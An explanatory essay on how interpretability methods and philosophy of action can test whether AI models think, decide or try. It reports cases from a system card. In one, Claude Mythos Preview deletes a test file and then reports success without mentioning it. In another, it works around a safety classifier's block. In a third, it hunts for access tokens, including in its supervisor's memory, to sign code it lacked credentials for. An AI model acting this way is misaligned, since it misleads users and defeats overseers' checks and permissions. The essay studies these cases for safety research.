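# How to Tell Whether an AI System Is Thinking, Deciding or Trying

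## What a model represents and what it does

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained AI model is doing by examining its internal workings. Much of this work consists of finding internal states and describing what they are about. Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) and label it "deception". The direction is active when the model summarises a novel about a swindler, and also when it finishes a programming job and reports that everything works without mentioning that it deleted a file. In the first case, the model is describing a character's deceit. In the second, it may be deceiving its user or only writing a careless report, and researchers can't tell which from the label alone.

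Anthropic saw both halves of this example while training Claude Mythos Preview, one of its Claude models. The model's April 2026 system card, the developer's report on its abilities and risks, describes a scan of training transcripts for internal features tied to deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concerns. The team had to discard whole clusters of hits because the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. In a different transcript, the model was told to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, and it deleted that test's file. It then reported that the five tests passed and did not mention the deletion.

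### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces it one token at a time. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately.

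Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out, each adds its output to what was already there:

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here x(l) is the vector at a token as it enters layer l. This running total is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Because layers change the stream only by addition, researchers can treat its state as a sum of contributions and look for directions in it that are associated with particular concepts. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed or random rule uses these scores to pick a token, which is added to the text before the process repeats. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that many models write this way before their answer.

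Single neurons are hard to label because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions. In this field, "feature" usually means one of these entries.

Four tools recur in nearly every experiment on these states. One is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from the model's activations. To detect deception, they train it on examples labeled honest or deceptive, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

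In steering, researchers add a chosen vector to a model's activations during a run to see how its behaviour changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, says steering gives precise control without retraining, but warns that it depends on a good vector and that it is unclear how far the effects generalise.

Patching replaces some activations in one run with values from another run, or with edited values. Suppose a corrupted prompt makes a model lose its original answer. If restoring one layer's original values brings that answer back, the layer contributes to it. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a caution from earlier methodological work that such a result is evidence of a causal contribution under one setup, not a complete account of the algorithm.

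Ablation removes part of a model's activations, for instance by setting a direction to zero, to see what the model can no longer do. If zeroing a "California" direction stops the model from naming the capital of the state that contains Los Angeles, the model was relying on that direction.

### How a state gets its meaning

Researchers who interpret a model need grounds for the labels they give to what they find inside it. The word "feature" tends to hide this need. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post that introduces interpretability researchers to the philosophy of representation, shows that influential papers use the word both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for something outside it, such as a dog's snout. Philosophers call the thing inside the vehicle and what it stands for the content. A researcher can be quite sure they have found a vehicle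 and still be wrong about its content.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds two principles in most theories of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. One appeals to information: a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of evolution or of training. For example, certain neurons in the visual system fire when an edge at a certain angle is in view, so they represent edges at that angle. The other appeals to use, meaning the state's effects. Roughly, a state represents cats when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at cats.

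Probes test whether a model's internal states carry information about something. Labels that researchers assign by reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly also rely on this kind of evidence. Steering, patching and ablation test whether the model uses that information. Neither kind of evidence is enough alone to establish what a state represents. Information works well for perception but poorly for abstract contents such as addition or democracy. Correlations are also easy to find, because a network can carry information about many things that play no part in what it does. Evidence of use works better for abstract contents, but it often fits several possible contents.

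The most convincing experiments both probe a network's activations and edit them. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to read the positions of the pieces from its activations. This showed that the activations contain information about the board. Researchers can then edit the activations so that a black piece on the square e4 becomes a white one, and the network makes moves that suit a white piece there. Chalmers considers the two results together stronger evidence that the network represents the board than the probe results alone.

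Evidence from use alone can also mislead. Kevin Meng and colleagues used patching to find the layers in which a language model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, and edited them so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the edit did not work in reverse. When given a sentence about a tower in Rome to complete, the model did not name the Eiffel Tower. The edit therefore changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

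The demand for both kinds of evidence has already changed how researchers talk about belief in models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount how researchers in early probing studies claimed to have extracted a model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state carrying information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour appropriate to that information. Later experimenters added interventions to check whether models used the states in this way.

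A careful researcher would check that the "deception" direction is active when the text involves deceit, and that it affects what the model writes. If both are true, the direction represents deceit by any reasonable standard, but it still doesn't distinguish the summary of the novel from the misleading report.

### From concepts to propositions to attitudes

Chalmers argues that labels like "deception" are incomplete because they name only concepts, as "Paris" and "cat" do. Concepts combine into propositions, which can be true or false, and a list of active concepts does not show how they combine. This matters for safety because a monitor that detects "kill" and "humans" at the same moment cannot tell whether the model represents *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*.

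A system can take different stances to the same proposition, so knowing which propositions it represents is still not enough. Philosophers call these stances propositional attitudes, and they include believing, wanting, intending, and supposing something for the sake of argument. Chalmers's example is the proposition that Australians are unsuccessful, which stands in for any negative judgement about a group. A lending system that has this as a belief has a questionable model of the world, while one that has it as a goal is working to make it true. Williams and colleagues draw the same contrast with a system that might believe a house is on fire or might intend it to be. They call the question of how models realise such differences important and under-investigated.

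How we interpret a model's behaviour can depend heavily on its attitude towards what it represents. In one episode from the Anthropic system card, the content was fairly clear but the attitude was not. A safety classifier blocked Claude Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then wrote a version that let the user add the setting at launch. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violation fired as it wrote, but verbal descriptions of its activations, produced by a separate tool, presented the workaround as a legitimate way to meet the request. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the fact that the model was getting round a check, and did not show that it thought this was wrong.

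Chalmers works with what he calls generalised propositional attitudes, which avoids the objection many people will have to attributing beliefs and desires to software. A thermostat has no mind, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70 degrees. A language model can have models and goals in the same minimal sense. Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from dormant ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, active attitudes would be in the activations and dormant ones in the weights, which training has fixed.

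### A log of thoughts

The practical target that Chalmers sets is thought logging: a system that takes the computational facts about an AI and prints out its attitudes as they come and go. It carries over to machines a project of interpretation that Donald Davidson and David Lewis set out for people in the 1970s. His sample log for a chess-playing system comes, in paraphrase, to this:

| Attitude | Content |
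|---|---|
| Goal | Winning the present game |
| Judgement, 80% confident | Queen to f8 (Qf8) leads to a win |
| Goal | Playing Qf8 |
| Action | Playing Qf8 |

A full log would be endless, because anyone who believes one thing also believes countless trivial consequences of it. He would therefore limit the entries to active or significant attitudes. He also describes an extension, reason logging, which would link each attitude to any later one that it played a substantial part in producing.

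Existing methods are a long way from this. Chalmers reviews them and finds that they mostly identify concepts, sometimes something like belief, and few other attitudes. Patching studies like the Eiffel Tower one look for stored facts, one at a time. Probes can detect whole propositions. Jiahai Feng and colleagues built one that finds the names and countries active in a model and then matches each name to its country, so that it can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. But training a probe requires knowing the right answers in advance, and researchers don't have those for a model's goals as they do for the positions of pieces on an Othello board.

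Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled data and can find contents that nobody thought to look for. The largest one in Anthropic's 2024 study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, about 100 of them active at a time, and just under half seemed interpretable. Sparse autoencoders mainly yield concepts, and even this can overstate what they find. One unit was active when the model was being sycophantic. A person can flatter without having the concept of flattery in mind, or having it at all, so the unit might mark a disposition of the model rather than something the model represents. Chains of thought, by contrast, consist of full sentences that can include goals and probabilities, but they are often inaccurate or incomplete accounts of the processing behind the answer.

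The nearest thing to a thought log since then comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The better the rebuilt vector, the more the description must have captured. Their descriptions recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. They read like log entries and attribute attitudes to the model. In one test, the system prompt hinted that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. According to the descriptions, it knew about the reward, suspected a test, and was weighing odd against even without having settled on either.

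The descriptions invent details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens, but only for claims about the text in front of the model, which a reader can check. Claims about what the model knows, suspects or weighs can't be checked this way, though an intervention did support one of them. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the change into a steering vector and added it to the activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that the model had something like a belief about the reward, but much weaker evidence that it was weighing anything.

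### States and processes

Even if all these difficulties were resolved and the log were complete, a different kind of gap would remain. A belief or a goal is a state that a system can be in at a given moment, while deciding, planning and trying are things it does over time. So there are three questions to ask about the "deception" direction: what its content is (what it is about), what attitude the system takes to that content, and what process, if any, uses it.

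Two chess programs could both produce Chalmers's sample log exactly. One compares the queen move with a dozen alternatives and plays it because it comes out best. The other was trained on the position so often that the position triggers the move directly. The position also triggers the judgement that the move wins, but that judgement has no further effect. Most people would say that the first program decided on the move and would hesitate to say the same of the second.

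A log showing that a program went from not having the goal of playing Qf8 to having it doesn't establish that the program decided anything, because an experimenter could produce the same change by steering the program from outside. Reason logging helps more, since it would reveal that in the second program the judgement contributed nothing to the move. But a link records only that one state helped to produce another, which also happens in a thermostat when its reading and its target together switch on the heating. Whether anything was decided depends on how the states produced one another and on what else could have happened.

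Trying is also spread over a series of steps. Anthropic reports a session in which a user asked Claude Mythos Preview to submit a signed code change, although the model lacked the credentials to sign it. The model said so, and the user answered that it had managed before. The model then searched the settings of the program that supervised it, looked through the file system for access tokens, and finally attempted to extract them from that program's live memory. Features labeled as persisting after failure and switching to a fallback method were active along the way. Those labels would fit equally well if a model were reading a debugging manual. The sequence of actions is what suggests trying, because the goal stayed the same while one route after another failed.

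The timing of a representation can also be evidence against a process that its content suggests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, along with a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different answer. Descriptions of its activations mentioned deception, which would be enough to trigger a monitor for that concept. But deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team therefore interpreted the activations as representing the discrepancy rather than a plan to deceive. A separate causal analysis was consistent with this interpretation. It showed that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied more on that figure than on the tool's output.

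Sometimes a model reports a process that did not take place. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, considers a game in which a model must secretly pick a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks for the number and the model answers 7. With fixed weights, the tokens so far determine the model's state, and that state determines the scores from which the next token is drawn. If the game is run many times with randomness allowed only in the final reply, every run is in the same state when the question arrives, yet the answers may differ. If one run ends in 7 and another in 3, the model cannot have picked 7 earlier in the first and 3 earlier in the second. The model may have favoured some numbers all along, and a good log would show that, but an entry saying that it chose 7 at the start would be false.

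## Stating the claim: what would count as thinking, deciding or trying

When a model in the number game answers 7, researchers could know every score it computed and still disagree about whether it decided on 7, partly because they mean different things by "decided". A claim that a model decided, tried or thought can be shown false only if whoever makes it says what the process involves and what else could have produced the same output. They need marks, which are testable features that the process should have and the alternatives should lack. Philosophers of action have long argued over how deciding differs from wanting and how trying to bring something about differs from merely causing it, and many of their distinctions provide usable marks.

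### Deciding

In *Free Will and Science*, Alfred Mele (2011) takes deciding to do something to be the momentary mental action of forming an intention to do it. Deliberation may come first, but it is a separate activity and takes time. Mele also holds that every decision about what to do arises partly from uncertainty about what to do. His example is Al, who unlocks his office door every morning out of habit. Al intends to unlock it but has no need to decide to. If he had heard a fight inside, he might have stopped to consider walking away and then decided to unlock the door.

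Training gives models many habits, and a model that refuses to write a threatening letter may be acting out of habit, as Al does when he turns his key. The refusal can still serve a purpose, but calling it a decision adds the claim that more than one response was open for a while and that something then settled the matter.

Deciding also differs from wanting. People often want two incompatible things, such as lunch with friends and a class at the same time, and settle the conflict by deciding. An activation that leans towards one option is therefore closer to a want than to a decision.

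Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, try to measure the step from beliefs and preferences to action. Their agent, the language model gpt-oss-20b, moves through a small text maze, where it must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate the agent's beliefs about its situation, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the difference in value between the best move available under the estimated beliefs and the move the agent made. Over 3,194 moves, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes located the agent less precisely after reasoning, so more precise beliefs do not explain the improvement.

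These numbers need caution because the inferred values predicted only 29.2 per cent of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it. Guessing among four directions would get about 25 per cent. Some of the fall in the gap may reflect the better fit after reasoning. Three individual failures are easier to interpret. In each, the model chose a direction that was blocked by a wall. It correctly reported the wall when asked separately, so the information was available but did not determine the move.

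A signal that predicts a choice may not be the choice itself. Mele makes this point against the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, who asked people to flex a wrist whenever they wished. Brain activity began to build about 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved, but people reported first noticing an urge or intention about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding. But his equipment stored a recording only when a muscle moved, so nobody knows how often the same early activity occurred without a movement. The activity may have been a possible cause of a decision rather than the decision itself. In a separate experiment, people who had to press a button at a signal moved their muscles 231 milliseconds after it, which suggests that an intention to move now takes much less than 550 milliseconds to produce movement.

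The same objection applies to a probe that predicts a model's answer from an early activation. Researchers need to know what happens in the runs where the probe predicts one answer and the model gives another.

### What an intention does

If deciding is forming an intention, a tester has to know what intentions do. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1992) describes their roles in planning, using his own intention to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Because he intends to fly, he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. That intention and his other plans together rule out some options, such as the afternoon limousine, because he is meeting an old friend then. If he settles on a cab at six, that intention will normally control what he does at six. Intentions also resist reconsideration, because a plan he kept reopening every few minutes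 would be of little use to him or to his wife, who is meeting him.

Resistance to reconsideration has limits, which make it testable. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. They have to reconsider if they learn that they can't get in, but they normally have no cause to if they learn of another reason to go. Other discoveries fall in between, such as that tickets are more expensive than expected or that a string quartet is playing nearby. Bratman argues that it can be reasonable to stick with the theatre even if the person would reasonably have picked the quartet when choosing afresh with the same information. Reconsidering takes time and can disrupt other plans.

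A settled intention should make a system's behaviour depend on its history. If two copies of an agent have the same information about their options but only one has settled on a plan, a modest new consideration may change the undecided copy's choice while the other keeps to its plan. Donald Davidson, by contrast, compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given present beliefs. On his view, the earlier choice carries no weight of its own once those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

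We can't assume that language models have intentions in Bratman's stronger sense. He explains such intentions by the need to save effort and coordinate activities, and a model that recomputes its preferences at each token may have less use for them. If a model does stick to a plan, this may be because its earlier statement of the plan is still in the text, and models tend to continue a text consistently. A tester can check this by inserting a plan that the model never chose. If the model sticks to the inserted plan as firmly as to its own, the stability comes from the written text.

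Okcu and colleagues use a weaker notion that is easier to measure. They interrupt the model's reasoning at many points, force it to choose a move, and define action commitment as the earliest point after which its choice never changes. The median commitment point is 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning, and the choice changes six times on average before commitment. This method shows when the choice stopped changing in an undisturbed run, but testing whether it would have withstood an attempt to change it requires an intervention.

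### Trying

Trying may require less than intending. As Butterfill, in *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, presents the debate, Harry Frankfurt asked in 1978 what separates the things an agent does from the things that merely happen to it. Davidson's answer was intention. Frankfurt objected that a spider walking across the floor is doing something, and a spider whose legs someone moves with strings is not, although few people would credit either with intentions. (Butterfill does ask how sure we are about the spiders.)

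Frankfurt's own answer was that behaviour is an agent's action when the agent guides it. In Carter's summary, behaviour is purposive when it adjusts to compensate for forces that would otherwise throw it off course, but that alone does not make it an agent's action. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, for example, but the person doesn't guide them. Guidance doesn't always involve a visible correction, either. Frankfurt describes a driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction. The driver may do nothing, yet he is guiding the car because he is ready to step in.

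As the coasting driver shows, a smooth run is poor evidence that an AI agent was ready to correct errors, because the transcript would look the same if the agent had been following a fixed routine. To tell the two apart, the tester has to put an obstacle in the agent's way.

An agent may be trying for several things at once, so the tester also has to find out which outcome its corrections serve. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) imagines playing two video games, one with each hand, and aiming at a target in each. He gets a reward for hitting either target, but he knows the machines will shut down if he is about to hit both. He tries for each target because that gives him the best chance of hitting one, but he can't rationally intend to hit both because he knows that's impossible.

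He counts as trying to hit target 1 in particular because his adjustments depend on where he sees that target, and the attempt ends when he sees it hit. Likewise, if a coding agent pursued two incompatible repairs in parallel, knowing that it would have to discard one, it would be trying to complete each. Ruling out incompatible options is therefore a mark of intending, and failing to rule them out doesn't count against trying.

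The signs of trying are correcting course, persisting after failure, switching methods when one is blocked, and stopping on success. Claude Mythos Preview persisted and switched methods when it lacked the credentials to sign a code change. A follow-up test could supply a valid signature halfway through and check whether the model stops searching for access tokens. If it kept searching, that would suggest either that it had a different goal or that it was following a routine that, once started, continued regardless of the result.

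### What an action is for

Most actions have several effects, and the agent usually intends only some of them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action when some other action would be just as good for the agent if that outcome were guaranteed under it. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them.

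For example, suppose a full disk has stopped a coding agent's build, the step that turns source code into a working program. The agent can delete a folder of logs, which would free enough space but also destroy the record of a mistake it made earlier. For the agent, a finished build has a value of 10, the effort of deleting the folder has a value of −1, and losing the record has a value of 0.

| Situation | Delete the logs | Leave them alone |
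|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 |
| The space becomes free anyway | 9 | 10 |
| The record is lost anyway | 9 | 0 |

The entries for deletion stay at 9 because the definition compares the agent's actual choice, unchanged, with an improved alternative. Guaranteeing the space makes leaving the logs alone at least as good as deleting them, so the agent intends to free the space. By the same reasoning, it intends to finish the build. If a disk fault had already scrambled the logs without shrinking them, the record would be lost but the agent would still have its reason to delete them, so losing the record is a side effect.

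One of the cases in Ward and colleagues' paper has the same structure. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would no longer want the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but does not intend to destroy the car.

For the formal version, Ward and colleagues use a structural causal influence model. This is a graph of chance events, the agent's decision and its utility, with functions that say how each chance event and utility depends on its causes. A policy π is a rule that takes what the agent observes to a decision. An agent following π intentionally causes the outcomes O if there is a set of outcomes Y that includes O, and an alternative policy π′, such that

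E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set than Y meets this condition. E stands for the expected value. In the example the left side is 9. The right side is 10 when Y is the free space and 0 when Y is the lost record. Fixing both outcomes also gives 10, but the free space meets the condition alone, so the requirement that Y be as small as possible keeps the lost record out.

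The full definition also limits the circumstances in which the outcomes are fixed, so that lucky outcomes don't count as intended. For example, a video recommender that shows addictive clips may intend its users to keep watching, but it does not intend the viewing time that accrues when someone falls asleep with the app on.

The test has to consider sets of outcomes when an agent has more than one sufficient reason to act. Suppose losing the record is also worth 10 to the coding agent, because it wants to hide its mistake. Deleting the logs is now worth 19. Leaving them alone is worth 10 if either the space is freed or the record is lost anyway, and 20 if both happen. An auditor who guaranteed one outcome at a time would see the agent go on deleting, and might conclude that it cared about neither. The definition correctly identifies both outcomes as reasons, since both belong to the smallest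 set that passes. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking all of them is infeasible in practice.

Bratman's 1984 paper suggests another way to expose a hidden motive. A runner who intends to be at the start of a marathon on time will look for ways to get there. She normally won't look for ways to wear out her sneakers, even though she expects the race to wear them out. So a tester could free plenty of space and leave a backup of the logs where the coding agent will find it. The agent would then have no reason to delete the backup unless it also wanted to hide its mistake.

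Payoffs are usually unknown in real systems, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, which tests whether the system changes what it does when an outcome is fixed. They prove that this agrees with the payoff-based definition if the system acts optimally under every such intervention and switches policy only for a strict gain. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the far right of the level ignored it when experimenters placed it directly in front of them and carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what they did. Agents trained with coins in varied places took the nearby coin and did not continue to the end.

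Testers often have to use words to guarantee an outcome to a language model, and those words can affect its behaviour in other ways. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn the recipe. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have told the model what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. A control prompt that mentions C-4 but not what the user knows could separate these effects from the guarantee.

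Even a clear pass establishes less than the word "intention" suggests. A thermostat passes, because it stops heating once another source has warmed the room, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. The definition identifies what behaviour is for, but not whether the system ever faced an open question and settled it. Ward and colleagues also say that the definition captures commitment, because the agent chooses a whole policy at once. However, this model assumes the stability Bratman describes, and whether a real system has it remains to be tested.

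An agent's goal can also cause an outcome without the agent trying to bring it about. Ward and colleagues retell a standard case in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis's plan led to the death, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, takes such cases as a reason to define action starting from control instead of mental causes. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when ablating a "goal" feature prevents an outcome. The feature contributed to the outcome, but it may have done so without steering the system towards it.

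The law also recognises indirect intent, which covers the near-certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money is guilty of murdering the passengers, even if their deaths were not part of the aim. For many safety purposes, it is enough that a system foresaw the harm and went ahead.

### Thinking

Thinking is the hardest of the three verbs to define. A workable minimum is that a system represents information and uses it in steps, with later steps depending on earlier ones. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Los Angeles, a model that thinks it through represents California and uses that to reach Sacramento. A model might instead link the words of the question directly to "Sacramento", without representing California.

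Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, recommend treating retrieval of this kind as the null hypothesis, the explanation to keep until evidence refutes it. Their extreme case is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up answers that a large team has prepared for every possible question. Comparative psychologists have long used a similar rule, Morgan's Canon, when deciding whether an animal's behaviour calls for more than a reflex. It is reasonable to suspect neural networks of retrieval, because they can memorise millions of randomly labelled examples, which contain no principle to learn. Millière and Buckner themselves think language models do more than retrieve, because the models can also blend patterns from their training data into new outputs.

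A tester can refute the null hypothesis by patching, but not just by finding "California" with a probe. If the tester replaces California with Texas partway through the computation and the answer becomes Austin, the later step depended on the earlier one. A written chain of thought needs the same kind of test, even if each sentence follows logically from the last.

This minimum is easy to meet, and a pocket calculator meets it when it carries a digit. Some people will require more before they call a process thinking, such as that its contents are available for many different uses, or that the system guides the sequence. Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* follows Frankfurt in treating the difference between guided and unguided processes as the central problem about action, and the difference exists in thought too. Someone can work through a chess problem move by move, or the solution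 can just occur to them. Anyone who means "thinking" in the guided sense should say so, because showing that one step depended on another doesn't show that the system guided the sequence.

### Which system, and over what period

A claim must also specify what is doing the thinking, deciding or trying. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists David Chalmers's four candidates for what people are talking to: the model itself, the hardware running it, a virtual instance that may be spread over several machines, and the thread of a conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", terms that leave open whether it has a genuine mind. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) also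 locates the character in the conversation, sustained by a user and one or more models, rather than inside any particular network.

The claim being tested is usually about the network, the assistant character, or the whole agent with its tools and stored notes. The same evidence can support a claim about one of these and not another. If only the random draw separated 7 from 3 in the number game, the network did not decide on 7. The whole system produced the 7, but a random draw is not much of a decision either. Similarly, if an agent's software resends every failed request five times, the agent persists, but its persistence is not evidence about the network.

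An agent's plans can also be stored outside the network. Suppose an agent writes its plan to a file, and a fresh copy of the model reads the file each morning. The plan may control the agent's conduct and resist reconsideration for weeks, yet disappear if someone deletes the file. That would be good evidence that the whole agent has an intention, but poor evidence that the intention is held in the network's activations. Claims about the assistant character are harder to establish because the same network can write many characters, and a state found in the network may be part of how it depicts any one of them.

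The period a claim covers matters just as much. In the maze experiment, the model saw the current grid and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier positions or moves. It had to work out each move afresh, even when it followed a sensible route to the key. Any commitment Okcu and colleagues measured lasted for a single stretch of reasoning, so it can't support a claim that the agent kept to a plan across the maze.

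Within one forward pass, a single run through the network's layers, a model might settle a question or chain two facts. It can't try in the sense defined here, because it gets no feedback from the world to correct its course during the pass. Over a whole answer, it can revise as it writes. In a long task with tools, we can see whether it persists and changes its methods.

A claim about a long task doesn't automatically apply to its smallest steps. According to Shepherd (2017), a person's intention starts, sustains and guides an action, while lower-level states fix the details of movement. In Bratman's example, a skilled basketball player intends to take a jump shot and knows that the shot requires him to stop on his left foot, but he need not intend to stop on that foot. Similarly, an agent could intend to repair a program without intending each token of the repair.

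These choices turn a vague claim such as "the model decided to hide its mistake" into one that evidence can refute. The new claim is that, during this task, the whole agent at first had no settled choice, then settled on removing the record, and from then on would have tried to remove any copy it found. The table lists what to look for.

| Verb | Marks | Strongest rival explanation | Test that separates them |
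|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | An open question gets settled; the choice then controls conduct, resists small pushes, raises questions about means and rules out incompatible options | A habit fixed the outcome from the start, or a preference stopped changing only because nothing disturbed it | Introduce the same modest counter-reason before and after the supposed decision. It should change the choice more often before. News that the option is impossible should reopen the question at any time. |
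| Trying | Correction, persistence, new means when a route closes, stopping on success | A trained routine that usually ends in the outcome | Block the usual route. In a separate run, supply the outcome early and see whether the effort stops. |
| Intending an effect | The effect supplies a reason for the action | The effect is a foreseen side effect | Guarantee the effect by other means, alone and together with other likely reasons. Then undo it and see whether the system restores it. |
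| Thinking | The system holds intermediate contents, and later steps depend on them | The system retrieves a stored answer, with or without text that looks like reasoning | Replace an intermediate content and see whether the later steps change to match. |

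## Whether the question can be separated from describing outputs

Most of the tests in the table above involve changing a situation and watching what the system does. A sceptic could fairly ask whether "deciding" is anything more than a name for a pattern in the outputs. If it isn't, searching a model's activations for a decision would be a mistake, because the word would describe what the model does over many outputs and not something inside it.

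This doubt combines three questions. The first is whether deciding consists in anything beyond patterns of behaviour. The second is whether anything other than behaviour can be evidence that a system decided. The third is whether an account of the internal process explains more than a good description of the behaviour does. The answers can differ. Flu is an infection, not a pattern of coughing, yet doctors often diagnose it from the symptoms alone, and identifying the virus may not help them predict how long the cough will last.

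### Block's lookup table

The best-known argument that behaviour isn't enough is in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block starts with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist with about 200 lines of code that mostly looked for key words, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore drops the judge's verdict and considers a better definition, in which conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

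He then describes a machine that has this capacity. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because there are only so many words. A huge team of programmers records all those in which one party's side makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that start with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

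The machine meets the definition because it stores a sensible reply to anything a person might type, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He calls this view psychologism. His argument needs only one kind of processing that clearly fails to qualify as intelligent, and the view doesn't require intelligent beings to work as humans do. Block imagines Martians whose processing is very different from ours, and says it would be chauvinist to deny that they are intelligent.

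Block is writing about intelligence in general, but his point is, if anything, clearer for deciding. Suppose someone offers the machine a choice of two holidays, and it types that on reflection it would prefer the mountains. The machine has not weighed the options, and a programmer wrote the words "on reflection" before anyone asked. In Block's human example, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His moves are excellent, but his only decision is to copy them.

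### The size of the table

An obvious reply is that the machine could not exist. Block considers this himself. He takes an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes ("utterly arbitrarily") that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour. That gives

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counts more carefully. He lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, and finds about 10^367 possible inputs at a single turn. For roughly 50 exchanges, he puts the whole table at about 10^17,500 entries. (Multiplying it out gives something nearer 10^18,350, but nothing hangs on the difference.) The observable universe has a volume of only about 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than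 an atomic nucleus.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, turns the sum around and asks how long a conversation such a machine could survive. If speech carries β bits of information per second, a judge could say about 2^(βt) different things in t seconds. A store of N bits therefore lasts at most

t = log2(N) / β

seconds. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, β is about 16.7. If every cubic Planck length in the universe stored one bit, t would be about 37 seconds. Because of the logarithm, a universe with ten times the radius would add just over half a second. Once signals need time to travel from the store to the judge, the limit falls to about 27 seconds.

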